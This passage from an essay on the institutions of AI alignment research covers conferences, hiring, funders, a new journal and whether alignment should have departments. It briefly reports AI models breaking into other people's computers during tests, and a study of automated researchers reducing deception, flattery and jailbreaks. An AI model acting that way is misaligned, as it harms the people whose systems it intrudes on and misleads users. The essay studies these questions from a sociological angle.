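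The largest of these conferences, NeurIPS, accepted about 5,300 of some 21,600 submissions in 2025. Volunteers, most of whom submit papers themselves, review the submissions. An alignment paper therefore has to impress a few machine learning researchers who may never have thought about alignment. They will look for a clear method, experiments and a comparison with earlier results. When an assistant professor comes up for tenure, most of the outside experts her department consults know her from the same conferences.

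University departments suit some kinds of alignment research. Inferring people's preferences from their choices, attacking a system to find its weaknesses and working out what its internal parts do all produce experiments that any machine learning researcher can check. Zheng and colleagues found no penalty for interdisciplinary doctoral work in mathematics and computing, so a modest amount of philosophy in such a paper may do little harm.

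Work that is mainly argument, such as an attempt to say what it would mean for a machine to share human values, has a harder time with reviewers, though they do accept some. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which sets out how systems more capable than people might come to pursue unwanted goals, was a working paper in CHAI's 2023 report, and a leading machine learning conference published it the following year. Its subject was unusual, but it discussed training methods that the reviewers used every day. A philosopher with the same worries and no technical background would probably do better to apply to a philosophy department.

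Alignment also risks being absorbed into machine learning. A young professor who needs papers for tenure may choose problems that fit a conference's yearly cycle over those that would take five years to produce results. Machine learning specialists face the same pressure, but they have many colleagues to take up the problems they drop, while a department's only alignment researcher has none.

### AI majors, colleges and enrolment

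Universities have been quicker to create programmes for AI in general than for alignment. Carnegie Mellon opened the first American bachelor's degree in AI in 2018. MIT followed in 2022 with a major in AI and decision-making, which became one of its most popular within three years. UC San Diego started an AI major in 2025. The link between a new major and a faculty post is unusually clear at Tennessee Tech University, which also has a new AI degree. Its *Assistant Professor of Computer Science (Artificial Intelligence and Data Science)* listing advertised a tenure-track job whose main duty is to teach in that programme.

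The University of South Florida opened a college of AI, cybersecurity and computing in 2025, and the University of Texas at San Antonio has a similar one. The University at Buffalo created a department of AI and society and advertised for a chair. UC San Diego was recruiting professors for its data science institute, part of a newly formed School of Computing, Information and Data Sciences (UC San Diego, 2025).

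None of these units appears to have a department or a major for alignment. Their names pair AI with cybersecurity, data science or society, subjects in which students can expect jobs or universities already have professors. Buffalo's department of AI and society may come closest, since it could reasonably hire someone who studies how to keep AI systems under human control, but it could equally fill its posts with specialists in labour markets or copyright.

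The new units differ in whether they control their own faculty posts, which would matter a good deal to alignment. Boston University's Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences hires its own tenured and tenure-track professors, including an endowed chair of AI, according to Boston University's *Faculty Positions*. Tufts has chosen the more usual arrangement. Its School of Engineering is seeking a leader for an AI initiative (TIAI) who must be eligible for tenure in one of the school's six existing departments, according to Tufts University's *Employment opportunities*. Boston University's choice shows that universities still sometimes give a young field control over its own posts, though data science had large numbers of students to justify it.

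Undergraduate enrolment in computer science has begun to fall after more than a decade of growth. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62 percent of the departments that replied had fewer undergraduates than a year earlier. Across the University of California, enrolment in computer science fell by about 3 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. The San Diego campus, which has a new AI major, was the exception.

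Some of this fall comes from students choosing the new AI major instead of computer science. They may take the same classes from the same professors, and the department loses nothing if it teaches both majors. Other students may have left because they expect AI to do the work of junior programmers. If the fall continues, deans will have less reason to replace computer scientists who retire, and they will fill the posts that do open first with people who can teach the crowded courses. In 2026 these are machine learning courses, which most alignment researchers can teach. A boom in AI majors could therefore bring more alignment researchers into universities even without student demand for alignment courses.

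### Professors and PhDs who go to companies

Universities also compete for these people with the companies that build AI. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2011, and 42 percent went to universities. By 2022 the figures were 71 and 20 percent, and the university share includes people on temporary research contracts. These figures cover AI as a whole. Nobody seems to publish equivalent figures for alignment, where companies may have an even stronger pull because they control the systems that researchers most want to study.

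Professors leave too, often without resigning. Samuel Bowman, who worked on language models at New York University, took leave to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Dragan made a similar move from Berkeley to Google DeepMind. Professors on leave can use far more computing power than a university could give them, and some return with knowledge their students could not have got otherwise. But because the field has so few professors, a single departure can leave a large department with nobody to advise a thesis on alignment.

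The four students who finished PhDs at CHAI in the year to April 2023 went on to the usual range of jobs. According to Russell, Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Paria Rashidinejad became a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley's AI laboratory, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, the nonprofit he had founded. Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where her students earn degrees in robotics.

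## What Abbott's argument predicts for alignment

Nobody seems to have published work applying Abbott's account of departments to AI alignment. The sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser have come closest. They analysed 168 advertisements on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that steers many people into AI safety. According to the notice for a talk they gave, Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they called the field an "interstitial network" between universities, companies, governments and nonprofits. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of an August 2026 sociology conference paper, adds that researchers with mixed academic and commercial credentials hold the network together.

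Eyal and Thieser think the field's ambiguities help it, because they attract people with different aims. That describes where alignment researchers stand now, while Abbott's argument is about what happens to people in such a position over decades. The four predictions below are inferences from his argument, and he has not made them.

### Absorption into machine learning

Universities hire alignment researchers as computer scientists, their students earn computer science PhDs, and machine learning specialists review many of their papers. Machine learning researchers can also adopt a useful alignment method without hiring alignment researchers, much as sociology departments came to teach their own statistics. If this continues, Abbott's argument predicts that alignment will become a specialty within machine learning and that researchers will leave problems that machine learning reviewers don't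 care about.

This has already happened to one method, the training of chatbots on human ratings. Paul Christiano originated it at OpenAI, before he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, as a way to teach a system aims that nobody can write down as a formula. Most chatbot companies now use it or something like it, and most of the engineers who do so probably wouldn't call themselves alignment researchers.

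Established academics are also taking up alignment topics. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally at Harvard, calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* and says academia has plenty of students for it. In 2024 she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that specialists in language processing were moving into studying models' internals partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

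Abbott's argument implies that machine learning will absorb alignment. That prediction would fail if, fifteen years from now, as many people as today worked on alignment questions that have no use in ordinary machine learning, and they mostly read and hired one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a method that could help check this. It measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, in a network of more than 6,000 AI safety and AI ethics papers, and found high homophily and few links between the two fields. Ethics is not the field likely to absorb alignment, but repeating the calculation every few years for alignment and general machine learning could show whether absorption is happening.

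### Survival between departments

Abbott makes an exception for fields like demography, whose problems are stable and have strong institutions behind them. Alignment may qualify too. Companies will have to work on getting AI systems to do what people want for as long as they train those systems instead of programming their behaviour directly, and governments have begun to take an interest. If so, the field could last for decades in companies and institutes without any departments.

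The job advertisements fit this, since Eyal and Thieser found several kinds of employer competing for similar people and argue that the arrangement is not temporary. But they studied a field that was growing quickly, and demography and area studies looked equally healthy until foundation money became scarce. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), written for social workers, gives another reason for doubt. It describes AI safety as a community whose research circulates largely as preprints (papers posted online before review) from company laboratories. It also notes that the fashionable name has changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and takes this as a sign that none of these communities has yet become a discipline. Names matter to careers, as cyberneticists found when artificial intelligence drew away their students and money.

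Abbott's argument allows for both absorption and survival between departments, so either outcome would fit it. To test it, we have to say in advance what determines which one happens. The best candidate is a patient funder who pays for alignment separately from the rest of machine learning, as the National Institutes of Health did for population research. The prediction is wrong if alignment gets such a funder and still dissolves into machine learning within twenty years, or if it lasts between departments without one.

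### Dependence on a few employers and funders

About a thousand colleges each pay for a few sociologists, so no single decision can do sociology much harm. A field without departments has to get its money elsewhere, usually from fewer sources.

We can estimate how exposed alignment is from the September 2025 count of technical AI safety staff. Nonprofits and independent groups employed about 270 of the 620. If Coefficient Giving supplied 60 percent of their money, it was paying for about 160 jobs, or about a quarter of those counted. The largest single employer, the UK AI Security Institute, had 50 people, or 8 percent. Alignment therefore depends more on one funder than on any one employer, although the count probably missed many people at the companies. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced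 AI since January 2024.

A dominant funder can also influence which topics researchers choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do, "misguided". He attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Hendrycks prefers other approaches, so he is not neutral, and fashions also spread through disciplines with many employers. But tenure lets an economist wait out a fashion they dislike, which a researcher on a one-year grant can't do.

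The withdrawal of a big funder or employer would be a good test. If the number of alignment researchers hardly fell over the next three years because other organizations hired or funded them, the field would be more stable than Abbott's argument implies. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team was a small test of this kind, and it counts against the prediction, though the whole field was hiring at the time.

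### Weak control over who counts as an expert

A journalist who needs a sociologist can look for someone with a PhD in sociology, and sociologists decide who gets one. Alignment researchers award no degree, so they can't stop other people from claiming to be experts, and they can't easily show outsiders whom they regard as the best.

They do decide such things among themselves. The Alignment Forum, the field's most selective discussion site, requires new members to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the wider AI safety community maintains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues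 observed a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

This reputation does not always carry over to outsiders. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that claims on LessWrong, the open forum where many alignment researchers post, make some established academics see its users as confident beginners. Krueger also collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

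But these researchers have had a lot of influence without degrees in the field. Ahmed and colleagues noted that a fairly small group has had an outsized effect on policy, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Abbott's argument therefore supports only a narrower prediction, that alignment experts will owe their standing to personal reputation and connections, which a change of government can make worthless. That prediction would be wrong if regulators or insurers began to require a qualification that alignment researchers themselves award.

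### What does a department's work in alignment

| What a department does | What does this for alignment | Where the substitute is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Pays researchers | Companies, nonprofits, government institutes and computer science departments | Companies can close a team at once, and nonprofits rely on a few donors |
| Trains newcomers | Short fellowships, computer science PhDs and learning on the job | There are few senior researchers to supervise and no common syllabus |
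| Certifies competence | Selective fellowships, papers and references from insiders | Outsiders don't know what these are worth |
| Judges research | Machine learning conferences, forums and, from 2026, a journal | Conferences undervalue theory, forums review unevenly and the journal is new |
| Preserves knowledge | Preprint servers, forum archives and the memories of researchers | Nobody has a duty to teach old results, and companies keep some private |

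Departments preserve knowledge partly by making somebody teach it every year, which keeps it in use in a way that leaving preprints online does not. According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent existing methods.

Some knowledge never reaches a preprint. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers before publication, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. He said that people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. When a project ends unpublished, researchers elsewhere can't even learn that it failed.

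### A journal and an association

Until recently alignment had no journal of its own. In September 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of the new Alignment Journal, began inviting selected papers for review, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. In their first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, they had hoped for the first submissions in April at the earliest.

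The editors argue for a new journal on the grounds that every existing place to publish has a different fault. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in performance over understanding. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't count for much on a CV. Forums are extremely fast, but only the most popular posts get a thorough review, and universities give no credit for posts.

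The Alignment Journal's most unusual feature is that it intends to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses for $300. The editors tried a simpler version on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 a paper, and found little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries. They had not yet asked the participants what they thought of the payments.

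The new journal's scope is close to what Abbott would recommend. Its editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or an argument precise enough to be wrong. Such claims nearly fit the definition of problem-portable knowledge, the kind Abbott expects to last. The editors will normally reject benchmark papers, tests of what a particular model can do, and training techniques whose main merit is a good score. Much of what companies pay alignment researchers to do falls into these categories, so the journal will serve only part of the field. It is also unlikely to review papers on governance for now.

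An assistant professor in a computer science department may hesitate to submit to the Alignment Journal. Her department knows how to value a NeurIPS paper but has never heard of the journal. The journal also does not allow authors to publish the same work elsewhere, though it will consider a greatly expanded version of a conference paper. The eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, which should help. One of the seven advisers is Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician on OpenAI's safety team who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The funding is less secure. A pooled donor fund is paying for the first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research.

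The largest new association is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which grew out of a steering committee that Stuart Russell chaired in 2024. It became a nonprofit that November and now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, one of its member organisations. Its second conference brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to Paris in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). The proceedings IASEAI published in July contain 58 items, including papers on privacy in language models and on which tasks people want robots to do.

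IASEAI therefore covers a much wider subject than alignment. The American Social Science Association was similarly broad, but the specialists who left it to form their own societies had university posts to go to. Alignment researchers who left IASEAI would have no departments of their own. The field also has smaller meetings, such as the Technical AI Safety Conference, which scheduled its third edition for Oxford in May 2026. The conference is free and requires no research experience, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*.

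An association could still set standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials, document how others can verify their claims and disclose attempts to break their own results. This would let outsiders check the work without knowing the researchers. But nobody can make researchers follow the code. A professional body could expel members who broke it, though expulsion matters only if employers care about membership.

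### Psychoanalysts and actuaries

Two older occupations have trained their own successors without relying on university departments, and both have lasted for more than a century.

Sigmund Freud's followers opened a clinic in Berlin in 1920 and developed a training course there that institutes elsewhere copied. Trainees underwent analysis themselves, treated patients under supervision and attended seminars. They paid for all of this, including several sessions a week with a senior analyst for years, so the institutes needed neither grants nor undergraduates. The institutes' senior members controlled who became an analyst.

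Psychoanalysts were especially influential in the United States after the Second World War, when they ran many university psychiatry departments. But their institutes depended on fees from trainees and had little money or reason to do research. When drugs and shorter therapies arrived, analysts had few controlled trials to support their treatment. Psychiatry's diagnostic manual dropped much of their vocabulary in 1980, and departments turned to biological psychiatrists. For decades, the leading American institutes admitted almost no one but physicians, until psychologists sued them in the 1980s and won entry through a settlement. In 1996 Otto Kernberg, a prominent analyst, published a satirical list of thirty ways for institutes to destroy their trainees' creativity.

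The institutes still train analysts, so their system of reproduction worked, but they lost the respect of people outside it. Alignment fellowships also rely on senior people to vouch for newcomers, and Transformer raises a concern about similar isolation, since many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise with one another. The fellowships are financially weaker than the institutes because they pay their trainees instead of charging them, so they would have to shrink if donors left.

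Actuaries, who calculate what insurers and pension funds must set aside for future payments, developed a more durable arrangement. British actuaries founded an institute in 1848, and Americans followed in 1889 with a society that soon introduced exams. A typical candidate earns a degree in mathematics or a similar subject, joins an insurer and takes exams over the next six to ten years. Her employer usually pays the fees, gives her time to study and raises her salary when she passes. The professional society sets and marks the exams, so it controls who counts as an actuary without employing professors.

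Much of the demand for actuaries comes from legal requirements. American insurers have to file an opinion from a qualified actuary on whether their reserves are adequate, so they can't simply drop their actuaries in a bad year. A 1974 pension law also created a federal licence for actuaries who certify pension plans.

Actuaries have been less good at renewing their ideas. Economists developed most of the modern theory of how to price financial risk, and some later accused pension actuaries of understating what pensions would cost. After the British insurer Equitable Life had to close to new customers in 2000, a government review led by Derek Morris concluded that actuaries had been too inward-looking and slow to modernise. An outside regulator then took over the profession's technical standards.

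Alignment researchers could copy the actuaries' exams only if they had settled knowledge to test. Insurers can compare an actuary's forecast of deaths with the deaths that follow, and two centuries of such comparisons have produced methods that examiners can mark as right or wrong. Alignment researchers could set questions on known failures of current systems, but they disagree about how much we can learn from those failures about more capable systems, and no record exists to settle the disagreement. They would also need a law requiring their signature, since companies could otherwise hire anyone.

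### Companies and short timelines

The actuaries' success shows that an expert occupation can last without Abbott's mechanism. His argument is about universities, so it gives strong reasons to expect that other disciplines will absorb the alignment researchers who work there, but much weaker reasons to expect that companies will stop employing alignment researchers.

Companies also have a good reason to pay for alignment work. Customers wouldn't buy a chatbot that ignored instructions, and an AI system that breaks into other people's computers, as Anthropic's models did during tests, is a legal and commercial problem for its maker. If alignment is a necessary part of building AI, it doesn't need philanthropy and universities any more than the design of car brakes does.

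The comparison works for failures that customers or regulators notice, but companies have less reason to pay for research on systems nobody has built yet, or for research that might show their next product is unsafe. According to *Toward safety case inspired basic research*, deep, speculative questions about superintelligence first attracted basic scientists and philosophers to AI safety, but applied science is already taking over because industry and governments focus on the near future. Insurers needed actuaries, but legislators still required an actuary's opinion, partly because a company under pressure has reasons to ignore an honest estimate.

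A more radical objection is that the field of alignment doesn't need to last. The World Health Organization's final campaign against smallpox took little more than a decade. It didn't need a university department of its own, and its doctors and epidemiologists then went on to other work. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to match human abilities within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects this in two years may not even want to spend time writing papers. If a university decided today to open a department, it might hire its first professors in 2027 or 2028, and their first PhD students would finish in about 2033.

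The smallpox campaign could be temporary because it drew on a permanent field, epidemiology. Universities had trained its staff before it began and employed many of them afterwards. Alignment can borrow from machine learning in the same way, but no older field teaches people to judge whether a system more capable than they are has the aims it appears to have. If that skill takes ten years to learn, a field that plans only three years ahead may not have enough people with it. Creating a department now would waste effort if the shortest forecasts are right, but not having one could do harm if those forecasts are a decade too short.

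### Automated alignment research

AI systems now do part of the research, which could make it less important to train human successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether they could reduce ten known failures in models, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its own rules). The automated researchers had to propose training methods and data that improved a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

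The automated researchers' best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvement carried over to a benchmark they had not trained on, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers the human ideas as a starting point did not help.

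The comparison is not quite fair to the people, who had one attempt and one working day. A researcher who could run experiments for three months would probably do better. The study also began from failures that others had already identified and learned to measure, which is often the harder part. The study covers a kind of work that the Alignment Journal rejects unless the work adds to theory, so automated researchers would hardly compete with the journal's authors at present.

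*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that handing the remaining work to automated researchers may be dangerous even if they are honest and capable. Many alignment tasks are fuzzy, meaning it is hard to say what a good answer looks like. People can't supervise such tasks well, and the results may contain systematic errors that neither they nor the machines notice. A company would then trust a system it had failed to align.

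If this is right, organisations will need more people who can tell a sound result from one that only looks sound, while automation removes the junior work where today's senior researchers mostly learned to do this. Universities already train people through work that has no immediate use, such as a dissertation that a machine could have written faster, and could continue to do so after employers stop. If machines also become reliable judges of alignment research, both the supply of human experts and Abbott's argument will matter much less.

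### Whether to make alignment a discipline

Some writers already use the word "discipline". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, describes the field as maturing into a rigorous academic discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call any recognisably cohesive research community a discipline, and think AI safety clearly qualifies. They invite readers who reserve the word for fields with departments to say "field" instead. The practical disagreement is over whether alignment should have departments or degrees, and few people have discussed that at length.

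Commenters on *Alignment versus AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, say that alignment should be a discipline because no existing one suits it. One points out that the disciplines that study human values are far from engineering. Richard Ngo makes a related argument in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He wrote "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" largely to express alignment ideas in the concepts of machine learning. He now values that effort much less, and thinks that he and funders such as Open Philanthropy made a significant mistake in pushing for it. Ngo does not propose a department, but Abbott's argument suggests that researchers who want to keep their own concepts will need positions where machine learning specialists don't control hiring.

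Departments would also give alignment researchers tenure and a source of income other than AI companies and a few donors. That would help with the work companies have least reason to fund. Transformer does not call for departments either, but it argues that the field gave up academia's inherited legitimacy when it built its own institutions.

People who want alignment to have closer ties with other fields have reason to oppose a separate department. *Mind the Gap!* calls for AI safety and AI ethics to integrate, and attributes their separation partly to their different institutional homes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a field's boundaries to have stronger effects once journals, funders and departments fix them. A department would probably also favour the methods of its first professors. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), on research with human participants in AI safety and ethics,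 warns that the majority in a field tends to set its values, as machine learning's preference for technical measures shows. The Alignment Journal's editors want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, partly to tie alignment more closely to the rest of academia.

Separation could also let other AI researchers treat safety as somebody else's job. This has happened in computer security, where programmers build a system and specialists look for vulnerabilities afterwards. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI objects on more practical grounds that academic computer science is not set up to pay for the computing power and engineers that the largest models require. A new department would have the same problem, with fewer colleagues to share the cost.

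The teaching numbers are at least as discouraging. If a hundred universities each opened a department of ten professors, they would need a thousand professors, more than the whole technical field employed in 2025. At 150 student places per professor, each department would have to fill 1,500 places a year. If majors alone filled them and took ten alignment courses each, the hundred departments would produce 15,000 graduates a year. Most would find work outside the field, as most sociology majors do, but they would first have to choose alignment over computer science or one of the new AI degrees. Like the lone department that renames its degree, the first few departments would also have almost nowhere to place their PhDs.

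A required course in alignment would be much easier to start than a major. A university that required it for its 300 computer science and AI graduates a year would need two professors to teach it. A hundred such universities would need 200, more than the 130 people whom all universities employed in technical AI safety in the 2025 count. The posts would last as long as the requirement did, but they would be in computer science departments, whose professors would do the hiring and could decide that any machine learning specialist was able to teach the course.
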